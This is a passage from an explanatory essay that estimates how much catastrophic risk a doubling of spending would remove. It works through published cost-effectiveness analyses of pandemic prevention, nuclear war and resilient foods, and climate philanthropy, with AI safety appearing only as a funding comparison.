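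The $250 billion would pay for a century of protection, including upgrades, so it averages $2.5 billion a year. To find the cost of saving one year of life, they divided it by the number of life-years they expected it to save:

cost per life-year = $250 billion ÷ (chance of extinction × life-years lost × 1%)

They put the life-years lost at about 10^16, or ten billion people living for roughly another million years. They estimated the chance of extinction in three ways:

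| Basis for the estimate | Chance of extinction per century | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| Survey at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risks | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 |
| Accidents and misuse in research on dangerous viruses | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 |
| Extrapolation from past attacks and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 |

The survey's median answer was 0.05% for natural pandemics and 2% for engineered ones. The second row starts from a consultancy's estimate that laboratory accidents in the US have a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year of starting a pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and quadrupled it to include other countries. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end in extinction, a figure they admit is "somewhat arbitrary". For the third row, they used a pattern in the death tolls of attacks and wars,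 in which an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as common. They extended it to events that kill more than five billion people and assumed that a tenth of those events would lead to extinction.

The highest estimate of p in the table is 12,500 times the lowest, but the 1% is the same in every row. The paper's main conclusion doesn't depend on the 1% being accurate. Spending the same money on preventing attacks that kill up to 100,000 people would cost at least $250,000 per life-year, about 150 times the highest cost in the table. The 1% could therefore be about 150 times too high before preventing these smaller attacks looked more cost-effective, provided that future generations count in full.

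### From 1% to a value of f

To find f we need a budget to double. Todd puts philanthropic spending on pandemic prevention at $1 billion a year, and total spending aimed at the worst pandemics at probably under $10 billion. The notes to 80,000 Hours' version of the chapter show where these numbers come from. The world spent around $130 billion on preventing and mitigating outbreaks in 2024, but most of it would do little against a new engineered pathogen. Some of it went on anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person. The notes also give Gregory Lewis's quality-adjusted estimate as $1 billion to $10 billion, whereas his 2020 profile gave $1 billion.

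The $130 billion figure is rough and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. The $1 billion estimate for philanthropy is firmer, since the grants of individual foundations add up to between $0.8 billion and $1.6 billion. But most of that pays for vaccine development, disease surveillance and basic research on pathogens, so the total overstates spending on worst-case pandemics. 80,000 Hours thinks the approaches most useful in worst-case pandemics get under $100 million. Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on catastrophic biological risks* likewise finds that most government spending on health security doesn't target the most extreme scenarios.

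Adding $2.5 billion a year to each of these budgets, and assuming logarithmic returns, gives very different values of f:

| What counts as the field | R | Doublings from an extra $2.5 billion | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most useful approaches for worst-case pandemics | $100 million | 4.7 | 0.2% |
| Lewis's lower figure | $1 billion | 1.8 | 0.6% |
| Todd's upper limit for worst-case pandemics | $10 billion | 0.32 | 3% |
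| US health security in 2017 | $13 billion | 0.25 | 4% |
| All spending on outbreaks | $130 billion | 0.027 | 36% |

The highest f is about 170 times the lowest, but what an extra dollar achieves depends on f ÷ R, and estimates of that differ only by a factor of eight. Pairing the 36% in the bottom row with Lewis's $1 billion would overstate the return about 66-fold.

Lewis's $1 billion is probably the best match for a p that covers only extinction, and it gives an f of about 0.6%. The bottom row is hard to take literally, since three more doublings would eliminate the risk. Replacing the 1% with the World Bank's 20% would raise the bottom row's f to over 700%, which is impossible. A programme that brings the weakest health systems up to a minimum standard isn't a scaled-up version of what the world already buys, so we can't use it to estimate the effect of doubling the existing budget.

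Recent US spending suggests that doubling the existing budget might do little to reduce pandemic risk. 80,000 Hours estimates that US biodefence spending grew from $17 billion in 2019 to $27 billion in 2026, about two thirds of a doubling. Todd thinks it is unclear whether we are better prepared than before COVID-19.

### Thorstad's recalculation

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) kept the $250 billion and the 1% but changed the value of preventing extinction. He points out that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed humanity would last about a million years if biological weapons didn't destroy it, but other catastrophes could destroy it first. If the total risk of extinction is 20% per century, humanity can expect about five more centuries (1 ÷ 0.2) rather than 10,000. At 1% per century, it can expect 100.

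Thorstad first added the background risk but still assumed that the 1% cut in biological risk would last forever. This raised the cost per life-year 400-fold with a total risk of 20% per century, but hardly at all with a total risk of 1%. He then limited the cut to the present century, arguing that we have little control over risks in the distant future. With both changes, the cost per life-year is 2,000 times the original if the total risk is 20%, and 100 times if it is 1%.

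With a total risk of 20%, a life-year costs $250 to $10,000 using the survey's estimates of biological risk, $60,000 to $3.1 million using the laboratory estimates, and $35,000 to $100,000 using the extrapolation from attacks and wars. (Thorstad prints $1,000 instead of $10,000 because his table gives the lowest survey estimate as 0.5%, not the original 0.05%.) He compares these costs with about $100 per life-year for the best global health charities, which is lower than all of them.

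None of this changes f. The second step limits the cut in risk to one century, which matches the original set-up, since Millett and Snyder-Beattie priced one century of protection and counted one century of threats. The whole 2,000-fold fall comes from a shorter expected future, which affects importance, not tractability. A shorter future makes preventing any kind of extinction less valuable, so Thorstad's correction weakens the case for biosecurity over malaria nets but does little to change its ranking against AI safety.

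The main reply is that the risk may not stay at 20% forever. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it falls almost to zero after this century and humanity survives for the full million years. Humanity's expected future is then about 105 centuries instead of five, and the value of the programme falls 95-fold instead of 2,000-fold. Thorstad accepts that a permanent fall in risk, which he calls the Time of Perils Hypothesis, would keep the value of this work high, but he mostly sets it aside in his paper. The disagreement is therefore largely about how likely that fall is. When readers raised his arguments with 80,000 Hours, Arden Koehler replied that reducing existential risk could still be very valuable, though probably not of "astronomical" value.

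Thorstad also disputes p. In his blog series *Exaggerating the risks*, he reports that many leading effective altruists put the chance of a biological existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1.0% to 3.3%, and argues that this is too high. In a forecasting tournament that 80,000 Hours considers the best available evidence, the groups' median estimates for extinction ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100, a 500-fold range that doesn't include uncertainty about tractability.

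### Is biosecurity unusually solvable?

Todd calls pandemics "an unusually solvable problem" because several known measures could work together. Laboratories could regularly sequence all the genetic material in waste water and flag anything growing exponentially, which would give early warning even of an unknown virus. Governments could stockpile protective equipment for essential workers. Building owners could install ultraviolet lights that sterilise the air. If these measures brought the average number of people infected by each case below one, the outbreak would shrink, and fast mRNA vaccines could then prevent its return.

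80,000 Hours adds that experts disagree much less about how to reduce biological risks than about how to make AI safe. Physical measures also avoid the weakness that led Millett and Snyder-Beattie to lower their estimate from 20% to 1%. An attacker can design a virus to evade a particular vaccine, but every pathogen must enter the body, and a good respirator filters out 99% of particles whatever they carry.

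Suppose each case of a new disease would infect four other people, and that respirators, ultraviolet light and early isolation of cases each cut transmission by 40%. These reductions multiply, so with all three measures each case infects 4 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.86 others. In the standard model of an epidemic, where everyone mixes evenly and nobody catches the disease twice, the share of people eventually infected, z, satisfies z = 1 − e^(−nz), where n is the number of others each case infects.

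| Measures in use | New cases per case | People eventually infected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 98% |
| One | 2.4 | 88% |
| Two | 1.44 | 54% |
| Three | 0.86 | close to 0% |

The first measure spares 10% of the population, the second 34% and the third 54%. The order doesn't matter, since all three are equally effective and whichever comes last gets the largest effect. A donor who expects governments to pay for two of the measures should therefore give the third a high f, while a donor who expects nobody else to act should give the same measure a low one. (If the worry is extinction, the first measure is worth more than the table suggests, because the share of people who escape infection rises sixfold, from 2% to 12%.)

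The result also depends on how well each measure works and how contagious the virus is. If each measure cuts transmission by 30% instead of 40%, all three together leave 1.37 new cases per case, and about half the population still catches the disease. For a virus that starts at 12 new cases per case, roughly as contagious as measles, three 40% cuts leave 2.6, and 90% of people catch it. The measures may also overlap, since ultraviolet light adds little in a room where everybody already wears a respirator.

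Measures against transmission between people can't remove the whole risk, however effective they are. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that normal life uses. Such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and could spread through soil and dust. Respirators for essential workers would do little to protect crops and ecosystems. If mirror bacteria or something like them make up a quarter of the risk, then f for the measures on Todd's list must exclude that quarter.

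### What would such a programme cost?

The clearest recent cost estimate is for respirators. Researchers at Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit, estimated that a stockpile of elastomeric respirators for essential workers worldwide would cost around $50 billion over 20 years, according to 80,000 Hours. These respirators have a reusable rubber-like facepiece. Each costs under $50, uses the same filter for six months and lasts more than ten years in storage. If the whole budget went on respirators at $50 each, it would equip about 500 million people, with one replacement each during the 20 years.

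The stockpile's cost works out at $2.5 billion a year, the same as Millett and Snyder-Beattie's programme. 80,000 Hours says the stockpile would give "meaningful protection" but doesn't give a percentage. If it removed 10% of the risk, f would be 5.5% using Lewis's base of $1 billion, ten times the f for better health systems.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme at Coefficient Giving, is now much more optimistic than he was in 2017. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described a "four pillars" plan that his team thinks could cut the risk of extinction from the worst biological catastrophes by at least half. If such a plan cost $10 billion a year and removed half of the risk, f would be 14% on a base of $1 billion and 50% on a base of $10 billion. His 2017 estimate of a 1% cut was for a different programme, so both estimates could be right, but we don't know how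 much of the difference between them comes from the choice of programme.

Large programmes like these look expensive by the standards of people who donate to reduce existential risk. If p is 2%, the 2017 programme removes two basis points (0.02 percentage points) of risk for $250 billion. That is $125 billion per basis point, 1,250 times Zhang's price of $100 million. Halving the same risk removes 100 basis points, which at Zhang's price would justify spending $10 billion, a fifth of the cost of the respirators alone. Governments can reasonably pay much more because they also care about ordinary pandemics. Todd puts the economic damage from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion, so the respirator stockpile would pay for itself if it prevented 0.5% of the damage from one similar pandemic.

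Another test leaves out extinction. *Cost effective pandemic preparedness* starts from GiveWell's figure of about $5,000 to save a life and calculates that preventing all pandemic deaths would be worth up to $8 billion a year to a donor, which implies an average of 1.6 million deaths a year. A 10% cut would be worth $800 million a year. On a base of $1 billion, a doubling would have to prevent at least 12.5% of deaths to save lives for $5,000 each or less. On the full $130 billion, no doubling could meet that standard, even if it prevented every death. According to the essay, the 100 Days Mission, an international effort to have vaccines ready within 100 days of a new threat, probably meets it, though small sums may achieve little, as with the COVID vaccine.

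According to the same essay, ongoing surveillance probably would not pass, while Todd puts wastewater sequencing first on his list. The two judgments are probably based on different benefits. Sequencing would help most against a virus that spreads for months or years without symptoms, but an average over all pandemics gives little weight to that case.

Some parts of the field are so small that doubling them would be worthwhile even if f were tiny. In 2017 the unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning these weapons, had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, while its counterpart for chemical weapons had a budget of around $77 million. At Zhang's price and a p of 2%, doubling the unit would be worth the money if it removed just 0.005% of the risk.

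## How much nuclear risk would a doubling of effort remove?

Spending can lower the risk from nuclear war in three ways. It can make war less likely, stop a small war from growing into a large one, or help people survive a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. Leaving aside the damage from small wars, the risk is roughly

p = chance that a war starts × chance that it becomes large × chance that a large war ends in catastrophe

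Because the terms multiply, cutting any one of them by 10% cuts p by 10%. But the budgets for reducing them differ widely. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) estimates quality-adjusted spending on preventing nuclear war at billions of dollars a year, and all direct spending to date on emergency food for a nuclear winter at under $1 million. A single f for "nuclear security" would hide this difference, so each kind of work needs its own f and R.

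### Resilient foods against AI safety

Resilient foods are foods people could produce with little sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed, sugar from plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. The world stores about half a year's food. Denkenberger and colleagues cite an estimate that five years without sunlight would starve about 90% of the people who survived a nuclear war. They asked whether spending roughly $100 million on research and planning to prevent such a famine would do more for humanity's long-term future than extra money for AI safety.

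They used a Monte Carlo model, which gives each uncertain input a range, draws a value from every range, calculates the result and repeats, in this case 32,000 times. There are two versions. One takes some of its inputs from a survey, and the other uses the judgement of one of the authors, Anders Sandberg. These are the average inputs:

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
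| Chance per year of full-scale war between the US and Russia | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Loss of humanity's long-term potential if it happens | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the programme prevents | 30% | 20% |
| Chance per year of a sudden 10% fall in food production | 3% | 0.9% |
| Loss of long-term potential if it happens | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of that loss the programme prevents | 30% | 30% |
| Cost of the programme | $80 million | $40 million |
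| Years it stays useful | 20 | 75 |

Multiplying the first three rows of the survey version gives a benefit of 0.08% of humanity's potential for each year of being prepared, and the next three rows add 0.12%, for a total of 0.2%. So more than half of the benefit comes from smaller food shocks, such as a regional nuclear war or a crop disease, rather than from nuclear winter. In Sandberg's version, a year of being prepared is worth about 0.008%, roughly 25 times less, but he assumes a lower cost and a longer duration, which make up for much of the difference.

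Only the rows on losses and on the share prevented come from the survey. ALLFED, a nonprofit that coordinates research on resilient foods, sent it to 32 researchers of global catastrophic risks, and eight replied. Two of the eight were authors of the paper, and half were affiliated with ALLFED. The cost and duration come from an earlier paper by some of the same authors, which estimated the cost of preparing for the 10% shortfall only. The authors based the chance of war on a published analysis of how a false alarm could lead to a launch, then lowered it because 47 years had passed without such a launch. Their estimate excludes deliberate attacks and any war involving China, so it may well be too low.

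For AI safety, they adapted a model by the Oxford Prioritisation Project, Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey. It assumes that about 500 researchers will be working on safety by the time dangerous systems arrive, at a cost of $6 million each over a career, or $3 billion in all. Doubling their work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes, with a range of 0.1% to 10%, though this value of f is another judgement.

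The paper doesn't state an f for resilient foods, but its assumptions imply one. It assumes logarithmic returns. Going from $1 million to $100 million takes 6.6 doublings, so removing 30% of the loss works out at 4.5% per doubling of all the money spent so far. Sandberg's figures give just under 4%. These are so close to the 3% for AI safety that tractability explains hardly any of the results:

| Money for resilient foods | Times as cost-effective as AI safety (survey / Sandberg) | Probability of beating AI safety (survey / Sandberg) |
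|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 400 / 100 | 98% / 99% |
| The average dollar of $100 million | 20 / 10 | 92% / 97% |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 / 4 | 84% / 93% |

The advantage comes mainly from comparing a field that has spent under $1 million with one that is expected to spend $3 billion. The probabilities cover only the uncertainty within the model, and Denkenberger and colleagues write that uncertainty about the model itself and about predicting the far future is larger. To reverse the result for the next dollar, they had to move three inputs to their pessimistic ends in the survey version and five in Sandberg's version.

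The Unjournal, which organises open reviews of research, commissioned three evaluations of the journal version and posted them with the preprint, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*. One reviewer objected that the paper tested only a logarithmic curve, arguing that when money is spent on inventing a food, the entire benefit comes from the last dollar. The authors replied that early research is cheap and raises the chance of success. The same reviewer found it "prima facie absurd" that $86 million could prevent so much of the damage from a nuclear war, and the authors agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low.

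How much the cost matters depends on the curve. If the programme really costs $1 billion, that is ten doublings from $1 million, so f falls from 4.5% to 3% and the next dollar loses only a third of its value. But the average dollar loses nine tenths, which would leave it about twice as good as AI safety in the survey version. If the reviewer is right that progress comes in one step, the average is the figure to use, and the factor of 400 means very little.

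The model assumes 500 AI safety staff, but the 2025 count was already about 1,100, which on a logarithmic curve roughly halves the value of adding one more. That strengthens the case for food preparations, but the authors accept that advanced AI would cut short the usefulness of those preparations, either by destroying humanity or by providing much better technology. If that happens in ten years, the benefit of food preparations halves in the survey version of the model and falls by a factor of 7.5 in Sandberg's. In Sandberg's version, the next dollar spent on them would still do more good than AI safety spending, but the 100 millionth would do less.

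### What if nuclear winter is unlikely?

Food preparations can only reduce the risk from famine. An f of 4.5% for famine is about 4% of the whole catastrophic risk from nuclear war if lost harvests account for 90% of that risk, and 0.45% if they account for 10%. The f for preventing war is the same in both cases, because preventing a war prevents all of its damage. Doubts about nuclear winter lower p, and therefore the value of all three kinds of work, but food preparations lose the most value.

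Scientists disagree mainly about how much soot would rise above the weather, where it could stay for years. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, reports that researchers at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons doubt it. Ross sides with the first group and points out that the laboratories stand to gain from a more aggressive nuclear policy. That is a reason to read their work carefully, but it doesn't settle how much soot would rise that high.

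The US Congress requested the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). According to Ross, the report's committee found broad agreement that a lot of soot at high altitude would cool the whole planet, but conflicting studies on whether the soot would get there. The committee thought the greatest uncertainties were about the fires and how people would respond. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

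Uncertainty about how people would respond affects f directly, because resilient foods work only if governments and companies scale them up in time. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) concludes that, in the worst case, industrial food could perhaps replace farming before stocks ran out, but this is "by no means guaranteed". *Nuclear war nuclear winter and the food system* calls for field trials under simulated nuclear winter conditions, and a successful trial would be better evidence for the 30% than another survey.

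### Choosing projects without an estimate of f

Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a 2023 guide for donors, doesn't estimate tractability. It argues that nobody knows what would work best and that there is often no way to find out. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, so experts can't test their theories, and they disagree even on whether a promise never to use the weapons first would be desirable. Some projects could also backfire and make f negative. The guide takes seriously the possibility that plans for surviving a war would make leaders more willing to fight one, and that nuclear disarmament would push states towards biological weapons.

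It therefore tells donors to look for neglected work on the largest wars. Damage grows faster than the number of weapons. The Hiroshima bomb killed 70,000 to 140,000 people, while one study of a war with 100 bombs of similar size estimated 27 million direct deaths and over 250 million from starvation. Yet work on what happens after the first nuclear strike, including limiting the war and feeding the survivors, gets at most a thirtieth of nuclear philanthropy. If f were the same for this work as for prevention, a dollar spent on it would reduce the risk at least 29 times as much as a dollar spent on prevention.

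That "if" matters a lot, since Kwa's rule allows f to differ by a factor of 100. The value of f depends partly on why the work is neglected. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment told Founders Pledge that people on the left avoid the subject because it could justify new low-yield weapons, and people on the right because they would look like Dr Strangelove. These concerns about reputation don't affect f. But some funders may believe that nobody could control a nuclear war once it began, and if they are right, f is close to zero. The 29 also includes only philanthropy. Parts of the US military plan for limiting a nuclear war, and Founders Pledge couldn't find out how much they spend on it.

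### The MacArthur Foundation's exit

In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, one of the two largest private funders in the field, announced that it would leave the field after a final $30 million in grants. In principle, a large cut in funding should let us estimate f just as well as a doubling would.

MacArthur provided about $15 million of the $47 million a year in nuclear philanthropy, or 32%, according to *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022), though people sometimes describe its exit as a near-halving. Toma expected a net fall of only $5 million once MacArthur's final grants ended in 2023, because a new funder, Longview Philanthropy, planned to give $10 million a year. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a forecasting site, reports that funding fell from $83.7 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2021, before MacArthur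 had left, though the figures for the last years may have been incomplete. Founders Pledge put the total at about $30 million by 2023.

Funders have since tried to rebuild. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025) describes a joint fund of up to $10.2 million. Its first round drew nearly 500 applications and funded 12 projects for $5.44 million, according to Carnegie's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Judging by the project titles, between a fifth and a third of that money went to work on what happens after deterrence fails, far more than the earlier share of a thirtieth, but none went to emergency food. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Call for proposals to reduce nuclear risks* lists escalation, verification and governance as the second round's priorities. Carnegie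 also gave 20 organisations $8.2 million in January 2026, according to its *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded* (2026).

None of this has revealed f, because the change in risk would be too small to detect by counting wars. Suppose f is 5% and the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year. A fall from $47 million to $32 million is 0.55 of a halving, which would raise the chance to about 1.03%. Detecting that change from the number of wars alone would take about 500,000 years of data. If f were 50%, it would still take about 5,000 years.

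Expert estimates of the risk wouldn't isolate the effect of the lost grants either, because they would also reflect other events. Russia invaded Ukraine while MacArthur's last grants were still being spent, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

Smaller effects are easier to see. Toma predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain", which someone could check by counting the people who left. Founders Pledge's *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season* reports that the only dialogue between the US and China on strategic nuclear issues nearly collapsed for lack of money before a $200,000 grant revived it. This shows that funding keeps people talking, but to estimate f we would also have to know how much the talks lower the chance of war.

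MacArthur's reasons for leaving don't settle how much risk a doubling of effort would remove. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* credits grantees with keeping channels of communication open and with small reductions in nuclear material, but finds no "line-of-sight" to the foundation's goal of a stronger nuclear regime by 2025 or an agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. A programme can miss such targets and still remove a few per cent of the risk.

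### Philanthropic or government money?

Toma contrasts the $42 million a year expected from philanthropy after MacArthur's exit with $63.4 billion a year from the US government, much of it for the weapons themselves. Between the two is work such as the government's nonproliferation programmes, which Denkenberger and colleagues put at $2 billion in 2021. Suppose an extra $10 million a year for private groups would remove 0.1% of the risk. The f this implies depends on which budget we count:

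| What counts as the field | R | f |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | $42 million | 0.3% |
| US nonproliferation programmes as well | about $2 billion | 14% |
| All US government nuclear spending | $63.4 billion | 440% |

An f of 440% is impossible, so either the 0.1% is far too high or a private grant reduces risk much more per dollar than average government spending does. The second is quite plausible, because it isn't clear that most of the $63.4 billion reduces the risk at all. Some people credit nuclear weapons with preventing a third world war. Founders Pledge replies that the absence of such a war since 1945 isn't very surprising if great powers fight about two such wars a century. Anyone who includes spending on deterrence in R has to decide whether doubling it would make us safer, and it might not.

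Private and government money can also be hard to separate. In the early 1990s, grants from Carnegie and MacArthur paid for research that helped persuade Congress to fund the dismantling of Soviet weapons. Founders Pledge estimates that the grants totaled up to $10 million, that the government later spent $5 billion, and that over 7,500 warheads were destroyed. It credits the grants with a tenth of that result, or 75 warheads per million dollars of philanthropy. Dividing all the warheads by the combined private and government spending gives 1.5 per million dollars.

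## How much climate risk would a doubling of effort remove?

The answer depends first on which budget doubles. Todd puts climate philanthropy at $6–10 billion a year and all climate finance at about $1.6 trillion, so doubling philanthropy would raise total finance by about half a per cent.

Both figures are now too low. *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), the annual count by the research group Climate Policy Initiative, puts total finance at $1.63 trillion in 2022, $2.01 trillion in 2024 and roughly $2.06 trillion in 2025. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that philanthropy, including gifts from individuals, gave $11.7 billion to $18.4 billion in 2024. The head of ClimateWorks says in the Packard Foundation's *In conversation Nancy Lindborg and Helen Mountford* that foundations alone gave $6 billion, the bottom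 of Todd's range. Even at $18.4 billion, philanthropy was only 0.9% of total climate finance in 2024.

Neither base fits the definition of direct effort well. The $2 trillion includes $332 billion from households, much of it for electric cars and solar panels. A family that buys an electric car because it is cheap to run isn't deliberately working on climate change, but the purchase is counted. The $15 billion in philanthropy is deliberate, but that base leaves out more than $750 billion a year from governments, public banks and state-owned companies. If each extra dollar did the same good, f would be about 130 times higher for the $2 trillion base than for the $15 billion one, which is already more than the factor of 100 that Kwa allows between different problems.

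### What would doubling all the money do?

About $1.9 trillion of the 2024 total went to cutting emissions (mitigation). Abraham and colleagues estimate that keeping warming to 1.5°C would take $7.8 trillion a year until 2030, $9 trillion a year from 2031 to 2035 and $9.6 trillion a year from 2036 to 2050, an average of about $9.1 trillion a year. According to 80,000 Hours, current policies would lead to about 2.7°C of warming by 2100.

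Suppose that spending $1.9 trillion a year leads to 2.7°C of warming and spending $9.1 trillion a year leads to 1.5°C. Moving from the lower budget to the higher one takes about 2.3 doublings and avoids 1.2°C. If returns are logarithmic, the first doubling avoids 0.53°C and leaves warming just under 2.2°C. If each additional dollar avoids the same amount of warming, the first doubling avoids 0.32°C.

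The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, estimates that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. Avoiding 0.53°C of warming therefore means avoiding about 1.2 trillion tonnes, or 32 years of emissions at the 2018 rate. The extra spending would come to $50 trillion by 2050, or $42 a tonne.

To get f, we also need to know how damage rises with temperature. *A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy* (Ackva, Sandkühler and Buxton-Walsh, 2021) uses an economic model in which damage grows about fivefold between 1.5°C and 3°C and another eightfold between 3°C and 6°C. On that curve, damage at just under 2.2°C is about 40% lower than at 2.7°C, so f is 40%. f would be higher for deaths. 80,000 Hours cites a study by Daniel Bressler that projects 9 million excess deaths by 2100 at 2.4°C and 83 million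 at 4.1°C. On a curve through those two points, the same doubling prevents about 60% of deaths.

These estimates assume that spending would otherwise stay at $1.9 trillion until 2050. But mitigation finance grew by 7% in 2024, and at that rate it will double in about ten years without extra effort. If the 2.7°C projection already includes similar growth, the doubling has to be on top of it. The calculation also ignores falling prices and assumes that the new money is spent in line with the 1.5°C pathway. Nearly 95% of mitigation finance now goes to energy, transport and buildings, while industry gets $29 billion.

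### What would doubling philanthropy do?

An extra $15 billion a year, the middle of ClimateWorks' range, would raise mitigation finance by 0.8%, or 0.011 of a doubling. If donors spent it no better than everyone else, they would avoid 0.006°C of warming.

Donors can do better by paying for advocacy, which tries to change how governments and companies spend much larger sums. *How We Think about Expected Impact in Climate Philanthropy* (Ackva, Phelan and colleagues, 2023) describes how Founders Pledge chooses its climate grants. It assumes that a dollar of advocacy does as much as 5 to 20 dollars of direct work. The table also includes Founders Pledge's more optimistic assumption that advocacy averts a tonne of carbon dioxide for $1.

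| Budget doubled until 2050 | What the extra money achieves | Warming avoided | f, as a share of expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mitigation finance, $1.9 trillion a year | logarithmic returns | 0.53°C | 40% |
| All mitigation finance, $1.9 trillion a year | equal good per dollar | 0.32°C | 25% |
| Philanthropy, $15 billion a year | no better than other climate spending | 0.006°C | 0.5% |
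| Philanthropy, $15 billion a year | 5 to 20 times better | 0.03–0.12°C | 3–10% |
| Philanthropy, $15 billion a year | $1 a tonne | 0.18°C | 15% |

Dividing the 40% in the top row by $15 billion would overstate the value of an ordinary dollar of climate spending by a factor of around 100.

The main argument for the advocacy multiplier is leverage. The 2021 guide puts society's climate spending at 100 to 200 times philanthropy, so a charity that redirects even a little of it can do more than one that pays for emissions cuts itself. On the 2024 figures, the ratio is 109 to 172 for all finance but only about 40 to 65 for public money. The ratio only measures how much money advocates could try to influence. For the extra $15 billion to have a multiplier of 5, it would have to add $75 billion a year of useful spending, a tenth of all public climate finance. A multiplier of 20 would take $300 billion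 a year. One well-chosen grant might have a multiplier that high, but it is hard to believe that the whole field could.

### Where the cost per tonne comes from

The $1 figure starts from one campaign. The Clean Air Task Force, an American charity, spent about $4 million on advocacy for 45Q, a US tax credit for capturing and storing carbon dioxide. The 2021 guide makes these assumptions:

- There is a 5% chance that the charity was essential to bringing the policy forward by two years.
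- There is a 50% chance that the policy has no effect at all.
- If it works, the cost of carbon capture falls by 10% with each doubling of capacity, and halves by 2030.
- The lower cost raises use of the technology worldwide by a tenth of its average level in four scenarios for 1.5°C.

The campaign averts a tonne of emissions for $1.63 counting only American emissions, or $0.11 counting emissions worldwide. Ackva and his co-authors then guess that the charity's average project is a tenth as cost-effective, which raises the worldwide figure to about $1 per tonne.

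At $0.11 a tonne, $4 million averts 36 million tonnes in expectation. The first two assumptions give the campaign a one in 40 chance of having achieved anything, so it would have to avert about 1.5 billion tonnes if it succeeded. The result also depends heavily on the 5%, which nobody can check. If it were 0.5%, the cost would be $1.10 a tonne. The $0.11 figure can't apply to the whole field, because the extra $390 billion of philanthropy up to 2050 would then avert 3.5 trillion tonnes, more than enough to meet the 1.5°C goal by itself.

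The guide says its estimate "will clearly be wrong" but is more likely too pessimistic than too optimistic. The 2023 brief puts the uncertainty about a typical grant at a factor of at least 3,000, the product of a factor of 3 for whether someone else would have funded it and factors of 10 each for the success of the advocacy, the effect of the policy and its spread around the world. Multiplying the factors overstates the likely range, because independent uncertainties are seldom all at their extremes at once. If each factor is the 90% range of a lognormal distribution, the 90% range for the product is a factor of about 60, still twice the 30-fold gap between the 0.5% and the 15% in the table.

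Founders Pledge replies that donors only need to know which grant is better. In the brief's invented example, a group promoting American geothermal energy beats a European group promoting carbon removal in 91% of simulations, even though the value of either is very uncertain. Much of the uncertainty is about advocacy in general and affects both groups equally, so it cancels out when they are compared. This reasoning works well for choosing between climate charities, but it helps much less in comparing climate change with AI or pandemics, where most of the uncertainties aren't shared.

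### Expected damage or extreme warming?

To estimate how much a cut in carbon dioxide emissions reduces catastrophic risk, we need to know how much warming each tonne causes, how likely each level of warming is with and without the cut, and how likely each level is to lead to catastrophe. Scientists know the warming per tonne fairly well and can put rough odds on future temperatures, but estimates of the chance of catastrophe at each temperature are mostly guesswork.

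Climate change is almost certain to cause serious damage, but published guesses of the existential risk it poses are low. Toby Ord put it at 0.1% over a century. 80,000 Hours has suggested about 0.01%, nearly all of it from climate change making other dangers such as war more likely, and the researcher John Halstead's best guess is 0.001%. One reason the guesses are low is that, as Todd points out, most of the Earth would remain habitable even in the IPCC's worst scenarios, with 6°C of warming.

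Extreme warming matters a lot even for ordinary economic damage. The 2021 guide gives a 9.5% chance to its mildest scenario, 1–1.5°C of warming, and 3% to its worst, about 5°C. But an extra tonne of emissions does 28 times as much economic harm in the worst scenario as in the mildest, so the worst scenario adds almost nine times as much to the expected harm.

A programme's f can be very different for expected damage than for existential risk. Suppose there is a 95% chance of a cooperative world that warms by 2.5°C, and a 5% chance of a hostile one that warms by 5°C and suffers seven times the damage. Only the hostile world carries any existential risk. A programme that relies on treaties might remove 40% of the harm in the cooperative world but only 5% in the hostile one. Its f is then 31% for expected damage and 5% for existential risk. A cheap technology that spreads without treaties might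 remove 10% of the harm in the cooperative world and 20% in the hostile one, for an f of 13% for expected damage and 20% for existential risk. Founders Pledge favours work of the second kind because it expects most climate damage to occur in worlds where cooperation has failed.

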